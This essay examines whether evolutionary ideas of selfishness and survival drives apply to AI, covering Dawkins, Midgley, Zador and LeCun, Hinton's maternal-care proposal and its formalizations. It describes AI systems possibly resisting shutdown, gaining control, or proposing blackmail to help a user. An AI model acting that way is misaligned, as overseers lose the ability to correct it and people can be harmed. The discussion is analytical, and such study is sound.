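# Applying evolutionary concepts of selfishness and survival to AI systems

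## What "selfish" and "survival drive" mean in biology, psychology and machine learning

People have used evolutionary theory to predict what machines will do for almost as long as the theory has existed. In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler wrote that machines would in time hold "the real supremacy over the world". Evolution explains why animals compete for resources and fight to stay alive. People now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems will come to do the same, and whether evolution would be the reason.

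Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in interviews recorded between 2016 and 2019 and released as a Guardian film in 2023 that if developers do not program the first human-level systems correctly, natural selection will favour those that put their own survival above everything else. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich use the remark as an epigraph to *The Selfish Machine*, their critique of such reasoning. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued the opposite in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They wrote that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

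These claims could both be right, because Sutskever was talking about a selection process that might act on AI systems in future, while Zador and LeCun were talking about one that never acted on them. But both claims use words that mean different things to biologists, psychologists and engineers, and much of the disagreement over selfish AI comes from switching between those meanings.

### Natural selection and fitness

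Natural selection is change in a population that happens because heritable variants leave different numbers of copies. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, which Boudry and Friederich set out: individuals differ from one another, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in those respects. These conditions are not specific to DNA or to living things. Suppose that half the beetles in a wood are green and half are brown, that colour passes from parent to offspring, and that green beetles leave eleven offspring for every ten left by brown ones. After ten generations about 72 per cent of the beetles are green, and after fifty generations more than 99 per cent are, without any beetle having tried to bring this about.

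Fitness is the rate at which a variant leaves copies or descendants, so the green beetles are 10 per cent fitter than the brown ones. It doesn't measure health or merit, and it isn't quite the same as survival. A Pacific salmon dies after it spawns, and a salmon that lived for years without spawning would have a fitness of zero. Selection favours staying alive only to the extent that it leads to more copies. In living things it usually does, which is why self-preservation instincts are so common. Still, Sutskever's phrase about survival above everything else goes beyond the theory, which predicts only that traits that lead to their own copying will spread.

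### Three senses of "selfish"

The biologist Richard Dawkins popularized the word "selfish" in evolutionary theory with *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Organisms die, but a stretch of DNA can persist for a very long time as copies. The genes that exist now are the ones whose effects on bodies got them copied more often than the alternatives, so biologists can describe each one as if it were working to perpetuate itself. This gene-level selfishness is a way of describing which genes spread, and by itself it implies nothing about how an animal with those genes behaves.

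Behaviour counts as selfish because of its effects, not the actor's feelings or intentions. *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (Dawkins, 1981) repeats the definition from Dawkins's book, by which an entity behaves altruistically if it raises another's chances of survival at the expense of its own, and selfishly if it does the reverse. An oak tree that grew fewer leaves than it could, and so shaded nearby saplings less, would count as altruistic. For questions about selection, it is better to count copies or descendants than survival, and the two measures can disagree. A bird that risks her life for her chicks lowers her own chances of survival but may well raise the number of her descendants. Counted in copies, behaviour is selfish if it raises the actor's own propagation at a cost to others. By this definition, a computer virus that ties up a machine while it spreads behaves selfishly.

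A selfish motive is a psychological state in which someone cares more about their own interests than about those of others. Most people use "selfish" in this sense, which requires a mind. A selfish motive does not always produce selfish behaviour. Someone who gives to charity purely to improve their reputation has a selfish motive but still helps other people.

In honeybees, a gene that is selfish in the evolutionary sense can produce behaviour that is unselfish in its effects. When a worker stings a mammal to defend the hive, her barbed sting stays in the skin and she dies. A gene that disposes workers to sting can still spread, because the hive goes on to rear the queen's other offspring, many of which carry copies of it. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed the general condition as an inequality. A gene for helping relatives spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of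 offspring that the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring that the relative gains, and *r* is a measure of how closely the two are related. In most animals *r* is one half for full siblings, so a gene that leaves its bearer with one fewer offspring can spread if it gives the bearer's siblings more than two extra. A worker bee seldom has offspring of her own to lose, which makes *c* very small.

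### The dispute between Midgley and Dawkins

The philosopher Mary Midgley objected to the whole vocabulary. Her 1979 paper *Gene-juggling* was a reply to J. L. Mackie, another philosopher, who had recommended Dawkins's ideas to moral philosophers in 1978. It opens with the statement that "Genes cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous". Midgley argued that self-interest needs a self, and that DNA contains none. In her view, even a robin that drives intruders from its territory only wants them gone, and does not weigh up their claims and then decide in its own favour.

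Her more serious charge was that Dawkins used talk about genes to bring in psychological egoism, the doctrine that all human motives are at bottom self-interested. She pointed to his advice to teach generosity "because we are born selfish". She countered that observers see animal parents look after young that will never repay them, and social animals help one another out of affection, without calculating the return. She also attacked the genetics. Genes act in combination, but she thought Dawkins's picture needed each behaviour to have its own single gene, competing with all the rest.

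Dawkins replied that she had misread a definition. He said biologists use "selfish" to describe effects on survival, much as physicists use "charm" for a property of particles, and he denied that the usage was even a metaphor. He agreed that animals often act unselfishly, and a large part of his book explained how they came to do so. He also doubted that human emotional nature is fundamentally selfish. In his account, the biologist does the calculating, while the animal behaves in ways that helped its ancestors survive and reproduce. A gene "for" a trait makes a difference to the trait compared with an alternative gene but does not build it alone, just as changing one word in a recipe can change the whole cake.

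Midgley (1983), in *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, apologised for losing her temper and accepted that biologists use "selfish" in a technical sense, but still thought it a bad usage. She argued that a technical sense should narrow the ordinary one, whereas this one discards motive, which is central to the ordinary meaning. "Self-replicating" or "competitive" would have worked. Physicists can safely use "charm" because nobody would read a sentence about quarks in the everyday sense, but many sentences about selfish genes read naturally as claims about selfish people.

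Midgley and Dawkins disagreed less than their tone suggests. Both held that animals help others at their own expense, and neither inferred an animal's motives from the selfishness of its genes. Midgley even used reasoning like Hamilton's, arguing that creatures that pursued only their own safety would have died out once their young came to need long care. They still disagreed about whether "selfish" was a safe word to use. Midgley had the better case there, because Dawkins made the slip she complained of in his own first chapter, and in his introduction to the thirtieth-anniversary edition (2006) he asked readers to mentally delete the "born selfish" sentence. Writers on AI can make the same slip by moving from "selection will favour systems that spread" to "those systems will care only about themselves".

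### Why a trait exists and what moves the animal now

Biologists commonly distinguish ultimate explanations, which explain why a behaviour exists, from proximate explanations, which explain how it works. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) argue in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* that a proper understanding of behaviour needs both.

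Dawkins's ultimate explanation of parental care is that genes that make mothers care for their young spread because those young are more likely to survive and carry copies of them. The proximate explanation is the mother's hormones, her response to a cry, and her attachment to this particular infant, none of which involves a conscious or hidden concern for her genes. The taste for sugar works the same way. Ancestors who liked sweetness left more descendants because sweet food was rich in energy, but a person who drinks a sugar-free cola today wants the sweetness even though the drink provides none of that energy.

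A history of selection alone therefore does not settle what an agent wants. Selection for leaving copies might produce a fear of death, but it might equally produce devotion to offspring or, in a machine, a habit of pleasing the people who decide what to copy. Zador and LeCun are right that AI systems lack the history that gave animals their survival instinct. This removes one ultimate explanation for such a motive in a machine, but leaves open whether something else could produce it.

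### Survival drives and self-preserving behaviour

A warehouse robot might stop whenever it comes close to the edge of a loading dock. This is self-preserving behaviour, meaning an action that keeps a system running or unchanged, whatever its cause. An engineer may have written a rule that halts the wheels when a sensor detects a drop. Or the robot may plan its own routes and reject any that go over the edge because it couldn't deliver parcels if it were wrecked. That would be instrumental self-preservation, which means staying in operation because some other goal requires it. The robot could also conceivably have a survival drive, meaning a standing motive to continue existing, for its own sake and across situations.

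A robot that stops at the edge may have a survival drive, or it may stay in operation only to deliver its parcels. A change of circumstances might show which is true. Suppose a newer robot is ready to take over and will deliver the same parcels faster. If the old robot stays in operation only for the sake of the parcels, it now has no reason to avoid being switched off, but if it has a survival drive, it has as much reason as before.

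Writers on AI often use the same word for self-preservation as a means to other goals and as a goal in itself. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted in 2008 that AI systems would have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their builders explicitly made them otherwise. As Boudry and Friederich summarise his argument, staying in operation helps with virtually any goal, so this "drive" is instrumental. They call an advanced AI system selfish to the extent that its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, regardless of what its designers want. That is a survival drive in the strict sense, and it would be harder to deal with because giving the system a different task would not remove it.

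### The intentional stance

Talk of motives and goals assumes that one can sensibly ascribe them to a machine. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett explained when one can, using the example of a chess-playing computer whose behaviour can be predicted in three ways. From the physical stance, one works from the computer's circuits and the laws of physics. This is hopelessly laborious for predicting a chess move, but it is the natural approach to a breakdown, such as when the machine is unplugged. From the design stance, one works from knowledge of the program and assumes that it runs as intended. From the intentional stance, one treats the computer as a rational player that knows the position on the board and wants to win, and works out what such a player would do.

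*The Intentional Stance*, a Lancaster University course page on Dennett, explains that the test is whether we can predict a computer's behaviour by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires. Good chess computers pass this test, and whether they "really" have beliefs and desires does not matter for this purpose.

A player can say that a chess program wants to protect its king, and expect a defensive move, but can't conclude that the program wants to keep playing or would mind losing. The program does nothing to stop the user from closing the window, because closing the window is not a move in chess. Boudry and Friederich describe the goal of such a program as conditional and myopic. The program has no conception of what it is or how it came about, so it lacks what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls situational awareness. Attributing a goal to a program is useful in the situations where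 doing so predicts its behaviour, and the way a program plays chess is little evidence of what it would do outside the game.

The stance can also be applied where it adds nothing. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders' fondness for floppy ears already explains why cocker spaniels have them, so it doesn't help to say that the spaniels' genes grow floppy ears to trick breeders into copying them. In their view, talk of selfish replicators explains most where no intentional agent is doing the selecting.

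### Language models

Many of today's arguments about selfish AI concern language models, which are harder to describe in these terms than a chess program. A language model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Developers first train it to predict text. The network receives a passage from an enormous collection of mostly human writing and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the prediction error, and this cycle repeats a vast number of times. The resulting network can continue almost any kind of text, including the pleas of a frightened person or the threats of a fictional robot.

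Developers then train the network further to act as an assistant or an agent. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools, so it can read files, run code or send messages as well as write replies. Developers give the network good answers to imitate and use reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks, people or automatic checks score the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. Many copies can run at once, each responding to the text it has received so far, such as its instructions and the conversation.

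It is unclear what the "self" in a self-preserving language model would be. It could be the file of weights, one running copy, the assistant character that appears in the text, or the whole line of models that a company develops. One of these can end while another continues. For example, a company can stop a running copy and leave the weights untouched, or it can retrain the weights and keep the assistant's name and manner. Anyone who reports that a model tried to survive therefore has to specify which of these its behaviour would have preserved.

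## Where human motives come from and what follows if a machine lacks them

In their Scientific American article, Zador and LeCun pointed out that AI never evolved. They traced the human desire for power to the history of primates and argued that a machine without that history would have no such desire. Their argument therefore depends on claims about where animal drives come from and why some species compete for rank.

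### Zador and LeCun's argument

Zador and LeCun start by defining intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence in this sense helps achieve a goal but doesn't determine what the goal is. Horns can help an animal survive, but they don't give it a drive to dominate, and they think the same is true of intelligence. Animals get their goals from natural selection, which built instincts to survive and reproduce into their nervous systems.

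People associate intelligence with a will to dominate, which Zador and LeCun attribute to our ancestry. Among our often violent primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain rank and reproduce. If we had descended from elephants or orangutans, we might not make the connection. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for access to females. Orangutans live mostly alone, and only the males sometimes fight. Zador and LeCun take this as a sign that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Because AI systems have no such ancestry, Zador and LeCun expect them to have no impulse to dominate.

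If intelligence is defined separately from goals, it implies neither a will to dominate nor goodwill, so the definition alone can't establish that an intelligent machine would be safe. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligent machines, separates intelligence from goals in nearly the same way and calls this the orthogonality thesis. He concludes that a very intelligent machine could pursue something as pointless as making paperclips until it had used up everything else.

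A machine without an evolutionary history could still acquire a survival instinct in some other way, just as aeroplanes fly without having evolved. The lack of that history is a better reason to ask what would make a machine protect itself than to conclude that it wouldn't. Anyone who expects a machine to protect itself has to identify a mechanism, and the fact that animals protect themselves isn't one. Possible mechanisms include training, reasoning from some other goal, and imitation of human writing.

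### Emotion and care in mammals

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp spent decades looking for the brain systems behind animal drives. In *Affective Neuroscience* (1998) he described seven emotional systems that mammals share, which he called seeking, fear, rage, lust, care, panic and play. Much of his evidence came from electrically stimulating regions deep below the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that grew so large in humans. A small current in one region makes an animal attack, and in another makes it freeze or flee. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still chase and wrestle with one another. In Panksepp's scheme, the care system moves a parent to tend its young, and the panic system makes an infant cry when it is left alone. Low doses of opioids quiet those cries, and he inferred that social attachment had evolved from older brain systems for physical pain.

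This work supports the claim that drives and intelligence are separable, since much of the emotional behaviour survives the loss of the cortex. Dominance is not one of the seven systems, and Panksepp thought young animals learn about rank partly through rough play. Joseph LeDoux, another neuroscientist, objects to inferring feelings from circuits, because the circuit that makes a rat freeze may not be the one that makes a person feel afraid. His objection concerns what animals experience and does not challenge the claim that they inherit these circuits.

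In *Braintrust* (2011), the philosopher Patricia Churchland traced morality to the care of young. She argued that every animal has circuits for looking after itself, and that in mammals these circuits evolved to support care for offspring too. Mammalian infants are helpless, and a mother who felt their distress somewhat as she felt her own would raise more of them. In some species, this care extended to mates, relatives and companions. Humans then added language and institutions, and worked out moral rules to solve the problems of living together. Churchland argued that nobody would bother with moral rules without already caring about someone, though she did not claim that attachment is the whole of morality.

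If she is right, caring for others began as an extension of caring for oneself. That complicates any plan to build a machine that cares for others but not for itself, although engineers need not follow the order in which these traits evolved.

### Pair bonds in prairie voles

Oxytocin plays a large part in Churchland's account. The body releases this hormone during birth and nursing, and it also acts as a signal in the brain. Much of the evidence on attachment came from prairie voles, small North American rodents that form lasting pairs and raise their young together. Only about 4 per cent of mammal species pair in this way.

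Several lines of evidence made oxytocin look essential to pair bonding. The review *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* reports that prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in the brain's reward circuits than montane voles, a related species that does not pair up. Another review, *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, describes experiments in which infusing oxytocin into the brain made females prefer a partner over a stranger, while blocking the hormone with a drug prevented the preference from forming.

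Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, tested this by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable the receptor's gene. They bred three lines of voles, each with a different disabling mutation. Each mutant lived for a week with a normal vole of the opposite sex. The researchers then tethered the partner in one place and a stranger in another, and left the mutant free to visit either. Mutants of both sexes huddled with their partners, much as normal voles do. They also cared for their pups normally in the first days after birth. But the mutant mothers raised fewer pups to weaning, and the pups weighed less, probably because oxytocin helps to release milk. In mice, mothers without the receptor can't feed their pups, and every pup dies soon after birth.

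Devanand Manoli, one of the senior researchers, told Medical Xpress (2023) that these behaviours are too important to survival to depend on a single point of failure. Oxytocin may still play a role in normal voles. An animal that grows up without the receptor may develop other pathways to compensate, as the team suggested in Popular Science's *These fuzzy burrowers don't need oxytocin to fall in love*. A drug that blocks the receptor in an adult gives the brain no time to do this, which may be why the earlier experiments had different results.

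Later work found that the receptor does affect how quickly and selectively voles bond. Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, tested the animals earlier in the relationship. Normal females prefer their partner after six hours together and normal males after five days, but mutants of each sex took longer to form a preference. Even after bonding, mutant females were friendlier than normal ones to a strange male. Some groups had as few as eight animals, but a study of friendship found similar effects. The Transmitter reports that Annaliese Beery's team housed mutants with a companion of the same sex and found that they formed friendships more slowly and dropped them more easily. Beery told Sanders, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, that oxytocin matters less for how social voles are than for whom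 they are social with.

The vole experiments don't refute Churchland's evolutionary account, but they complicate its chemistry. Attachment in voles has at least two separable parts, attraction to a partner and rejection of outsiders, and no single molecule produces all of it. The care that mammals inherited is also selective. A bonded vole attacks strangers, and people devoted to their family or country can be just as hostile to outsiders.

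### Competition for rank

Dominance hierarchies are common among animals that live in groups. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) traces them to competition for scarce resources, in which the strongest animal gets first access. He attributes the human pursuit of wealth, power and status to the same instinct.

Among primates, rank depends on allies as well as strength. In the 1970s the primatologist Frans de Waal watched a chimpanzee colony at a zoo in Arnhem, in the Netherlands, and he described its power struggles in *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982). An old male called Yeroen lost the top position to a rival, Luit, and then helped a younger male, Nikkie, displace Luit. These manoeuvres fit the suggestion that intelligence served social ambition in our own lineage.

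The comparison between species is less tidy than Zador and LeCun's examples suggest. Female African savanna elephants, unlike Asian ones, have a clear order of rank, mostly by age. Young spotted hyenas take the rank just below their mother's, largely because she backs them in fights, so hormones can't be the whole explanation. Hens and paper wasps have hierarchies too. These cases count against the emphasis on testosterone, but they support the broader argument that the drive for rank is separate from intelligence, since wasps compete for rank with very little intelligence. Female orangutans also support it, because they don't seek rank even though they are highly intelligent.

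### What a machine without this history would lack

Some human motives are much older than others. Primates have competed for status for tens of millions of years and mammals have cared for their young for perhaps two hundred million, but organisms have protected themselves for more than three billion. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* does so without a nervous system, parental care or competition for status. It swims in short, roughly straight runs, then tumbles to face a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so it drifts towards food, and it drifts away from some poisons by the same method.

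Zador and LeCun find survival instincts in "even the simplest organisms". Their examples of elephants and orangutans are therefore relevant to whether a machine would seek status, but barely relevant to whether it would resist shutdown. A machine could lack everything that humans inherited from primates and still protect itself in a way as simple as a bacterium's. Most living things have a survival instinct without an impulse to dominate others, although the article's subtitle describes one as leading to the other.

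The evolutionary history that machines lack also gave people their kindness. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that guilt evolved because it pushes someone who has cheated a partner to make amends, which saves a relationship that benefits both. In Churchland's account, sympathy grew out of parental care. A machine that never had parents, offspring or long-term partners has no inherited reason to feel guilt or sympathy. A language model might pick up something like these motives, along with the nastier ones, but it would get them from human writing rather than from evolution.

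It is natural to expect a machine without any of this history to be indifferent to people. Zador and LeCun's argument removes one reason to expect it to dominate them, and also one reason to expect it to care about them. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, described present systems similarly in September 2026. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying, "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them," and reports that he added that our well-being is not their main concern. Zador and LeCun found this reassuring because people choose the goals, but Hinton finds it alarming because a system can hurt people while pursuing a goal they chose.

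### Hinton's proposal to build in maternal care

In August 2025 Hinton told Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts. He expected capable AI agents to try to stay alive and gain control as steps towards their other goals, and he thought plans to keep them submissive would fail once they were much smarter than people. He said the only example of a more intelligent being under the control of a less intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He also said that most superintelligent mothers would not want to remove the instinct even if they could, because they would not want their children to die. He admitted that he did not know how to build such a system.

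LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of his own. Under LeCun's plan, as summarised in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, engineers would build systems that can act only to achieve the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. These guardrails would include submission to humans, empathy and many simple rules, such as not running people over, and would play the role that instincts play in animals. LeCun added that parental instincts often lead people and other animals to nurture helpless creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat.

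LeCun's reply is consistent with the 2019 article. If machines have no instincts, their designers can choose which ones to install, and he expects them to choose well. In May 2026 he was still calling fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and wrong, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). But in his reply he also concedes that a machine without evolved instincts needs substitutes for them, which is a more demanding position than claiming that the machine's own nature poses no danger.

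The spillover also answers the objection to Hinton that a mother's care evolved because her baby carries copies of her genes, and no machine is related to us. A mother responds to a small face and a cry without checking for relatedness, so a designer could in principle copy her response without the evolutionary reason for it. The response can also go wrong, as when a reed warbler exhausts itself feeding a cuckoo chick that threw the warbler's own young out of the nest.

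Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs World Labs, rejected the comparison at the same conference. Egan's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports that she called it "the wrong way to frame it" and asked instead for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax, preferred cooperative relationships between people and machines to installing human values in the machines. Li and Hinton shared a stage at Ai4 again in August 2026, and The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology's risk to jobs* reports that she still wanted the public to understand AI as "a tool".

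Li's objection is about the human's position in the relationship. A baby with a perfectly devoted mother is safe but does not run its own life, and most adults would not accept that arrangement permanently. Good parents, however, try to make themselves unnecessary. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's research to argue that a good caregiver supports the other person's growing independence. A machine that cared in this way might satisfy Li, though Hinton's picture of a baby in charge of its mother does not include this kind of care. Rousse also warns that caring, in the broad sense of having things matter to you, is morally neutral, since members of a drug cartel care about their operation too.

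Others, including Harrison Dupré in *Mommy Issues*, question whether there is a maternal instinct to copy. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy had partly answered this in *Mother Nature* (1999), which collected evidence that mothers in many societies, and in many other species, neglect or abandon infants when food or help is short. Maternal care is real and has a biological basis, but it depends on conditions, and Hinton needs a version that does not.

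At the Starmus festival in Tenerife in October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton again asked whether a protective disposition could last in a system that can rewrite its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

### Attempts to specify care

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) formalizes the idea mathematically in a very small simulated world. In this version, the machine is the child, and a "mother" network teaches it to care about third parties. People in the world become thirsty and ask for water, and the child network can either bring them some or continue a task that earns it a reward. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the network has to replace it first.

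The argument starts with a proof that shows that if a network's objective and inputs do not depend on what happens to the other person, it learns exactly the same behaviour when the labels for helping and harming are swapped. Training therefore makes such a network indifferent, and concern for others has to come from outside its own reward.

Balogh supplies it by giving every possible action a score *g* between 0 and 1. The network learns the score from this target:

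*g\** = 1 − *C*

*C* is the lowest level of harm that the network can guarantee not to exceed if it takes the action now and chooses well afterwards. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps are left to serve a request. Carrying on with the task does no immediate harm, but it leaves too little time to help safely, so its score is 0.2. Replacing the water scores 1. A veto then removes every action that scores below one half, unless all of them do, and the network picks the most rewarding remaining action.

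The veto blocks a harmful action however large its reward, while softer methods fail when the reward grows. If the network instead multiplied each action's reward by its care score, an action with a score of 0.2 and a reward of 100 would count as 20 and beat a harmless action with a reward of 3. In a second experiment about speech, networks that kept learning with the veto in place completed 270 episodes without a harmful word, and caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes overall.

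Balogh's world has only twenty-seven kinds of situation, and Balogh did not test a child more capable than its mother. Hinton expects the machine to want to keep its care, which was meant to make his proposal safe against a superintelligence, but Balogh's construction leaves this out. Its care lasts because the network cannot alter the veto, which makes the system closer to LeCun's guardrails than to a mother. There is no general result on whether the network would choose to keep the veto.

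Hinton answered "Not really" when an interviewer asked him in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun. By then, however, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, had spent years on a closely related problem. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem consists of the cortex and some other regions, and it acquires almost all its knowledge during life. The steering subsystem, which is the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome specifies in advance, and these determine what counts as rewarding or painful.

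This arrangement is easy to understand for hunger, because the hypothalamus can measure signals in the blood. Social instincts are harder to explain. People feel bad when they realise that they have hurt a friend, but "I have hurt my friend" is a learned idea, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent it. An inborn circuit somehow has to reward or punish that thought without a built-in way to identify it.

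In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes sketched a solution. The brainstem has crude inborn detectors for things like faces and voices, and these could train a signal that is active whenever someone is thinking about another person. Imagining how the other person feels faintly reproduces that feeling in one's own bodily reactions. A circuit that receives both signals could make another's pleasure rewarding and another's pain unpleasant. If the other person is an enemy, the same circuit could work in reverse and produce spite. Byrnes presents this as a hypothesis, and neuroscientists have not yet identified most of the circuits it needs.

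Byrnes is concerned with a future AI that learns as the brain does, by reinforcement from built-in rewards, and not with today's language models. He thinks it would be callous by default, since its builders could give it curiosity and ambition much more easily than compassion. They might eventually copy the circuits behind compassion and leave out the ones behind envy, but human instincts produce decent adults only in combination with a human upbringing, and not reliably even then. In 2023 Byrnes likewise objected to LeCun's plan, in which a fixed module assigns the machine its equivalents of pleasure and pain, that nobody knows how to write the part that would make the machine kind. A rule against hitting pedestrians is comparatively easy to state because engineers can define a collision, but nobody has a comparable definition of empathy.

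### The argument from self-maintenance

Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Free University of Brussels, reaches the same conclusion as Zador and LeCun by arguing that living things have values because they have to keep rebuilding themselves. A cell constantly uses energy and materials from outside to make the proteins and membranes it is made of, and it dies if this process stops. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named the process autopoiesis, Greek for "self-production". The process can fail at any moment, which theorists call precariousness, so some conditions are good for the cell and others are bad. Heylighen considers this difference the origin of all value.

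Evolution then added ways to anticipate danger. An animal that spits out a berry because it tastes bitter avoids the poison. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they stand in for natural selection by stopping harmful behavior before it kills the animal. Pain, fear and the ability to imagine a thorn bush before walking into it are other examples, and the mechanisms that evolved later build on the earlier ones.

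Heylighen argues that an AI system has none of this. Its computation produces answers for people but does not produce the machine it runs on. Data centre staff keep the electricity flowing, and if the power failed, the program would stop without doing anything to restore it. He describes the preferences a language model acquires in training as real but borrowed. A robot body would not change this, because metal and plastic do not need constant renewal, and the robot would only need to recharge its batteries.

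Heylighen, Zador and LeCun agree that AI has no drive to dominate, but they argue from conflicting premises. Zador and LeCun treat intelligence and goals as separate. Heylighen thinks the two are inseparable in any real intelligence, because an agent without values could not tell which of the countless facts around it were worth attention. He expects language models to have absorbed ordinary human values along with human knowledge.

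Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, has a similar view of life but also specifies what a machine would need. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* he says an AI would need a self-maintaining body to care about its survival. The body's parts would have to depend on one another and on the outside world, with no guarantee that any of it will last. He imagines a robot whose skills fade unless it practises them, but which overheats when it practises too much. It would constantly have to balance these two risks, and if asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars.

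In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, neuroscientists at the University of Southern California, proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect damage anywhere on its surface. The robot would have to keep its internal state within safe limits, as an animal regulates its temperature and blood sugar. Man and Damasio expected such a machine to develop an equivalent of feelings, and to behave more flexibly because things would matter to it. They hoped that a link between its own feelings and those of others would then make it considerate.

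This design is close to Churchland's account, in which care for oneself comes first and care for others builds on it. It would also give the machine a survival drive. If the link to other people's feelings were weak, the engineers would have made a machine that cares about its own existence and not much about anyone else's.

Heylighen and Di Paolo give a plausible account of why organisms care about staying alive, and no current language model has a body of the kind they describe. It is harder to show that only such a body could give rise to caring. If caring means having a stake in one's own continued self-production, then machines without self-production don't care, but only by definition. Precariousness alone can't be enough either. A candle flame is a precarious process that lasts only while it draws in fuel and air, yet it has no drive to go on burning. Organisms differ because selection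 kept the ones that regulated themselves well, and selection might also act on things other than organisms.

### Harm without caring

Even if Heylighen and Di Paolo are right about caring, a machine can do harm without it. A virus outside a cell has no metabolism and does not repair itself, so it is not autopoietic, and nobody supposes that it cares whether it survives. Yet natural selection has shaped viruses to evade immune systems, and they kill many people. Cashmore (2026) similarly argues in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* that a life form can survive without consciously wanting to, and that an unfeeling AI system that modified its own code to compete for resources could develop tendencies towards self-preservation.

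Some people who doubt that AI has a will to survive accept that it could do serious harm without one. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people imagine chatbots have a self-preservation instinct because chatbots use language so well. She added that if a system has access to your bank account, the effects could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing".

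Heylighen makes a similar concession with his own example. A user who is about to lose their job asks an AI system for help, and the system finds incriminating information about the user's boss and proposes blackmail. The system has no interest of its own in the outcome and is only trying to be useful. Heylighen thinks developers can train systems to refuse such obvious wrongs, and he regards this as the real problem of alignment.

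Hinton expects a capable agent to keep itself running because its task requires it, whereas Di Paolo's view implies that a being that truly cared would put its existence before any task. They disagree about whether self-preservation can be only a means to an end, but an engineer trying to shut down either system would face the same immediate difficulty. The two systems would behave differently only once the task was finished or another system had taken it over.

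## How training a neural network differs from natural selection

Engineers train a neural network by running a program that makes a very large number of small changes to its weights. They do not write the network's behaviour themselves, and it can surprise them. Natural selection also produced animals through small changes that nobody planned, so people who ask whether a machine could acquire a survival drive often treat training as a kind of evolution.

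### One step of each process

Take a network with only one adjustable number, θ, and suppose that its error, which engineers call the loss, is

*L*(θ) = (θ − 3)²

The network does best when θ equals 3. Training starts at θ = 0, where the loss is 9. Gradient descent works out the slope of the loss at the current value, written d*L*/dθ, and moves θ a short way downhill:

new θ = θ − α × d*L*/dθ

The engineer chooses the step size α, which is 0.1 here. The slope is 2(θ − 3), or −6 at the start, so the first step moves θ to 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. At 0.6 the slope is −4.8, and the second step moves θ to 1.08. Each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so after twenty steps θ is about 2.97. Training a large language model repeats this step with billions of weights or more, each with its own slope.

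A procedure that keeps the best mutant can solve the same problem without calculating any slopes. It copies θ, adds a random amount to the copy, and keeps whichever of the two has the lower loss. If the first mutation is −0.5, the copy has a loss of 12.25, higher than the original's 9, so the procedure discards it. If the next mutation is +0.4, the copy has a loss of 6.76 and replaces the original. After enough rounds, θ again ends up close to 3.

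| | Gradient descent | Keeping the best mutant | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Nothing, as there is only one network | The copy differs from its parent at random | Individuals differ through mutation and the mixing of genes |
| What remains after a step | The same network with adjusted weights | Whichever version has the lower loss | More of the variants that left more copies |
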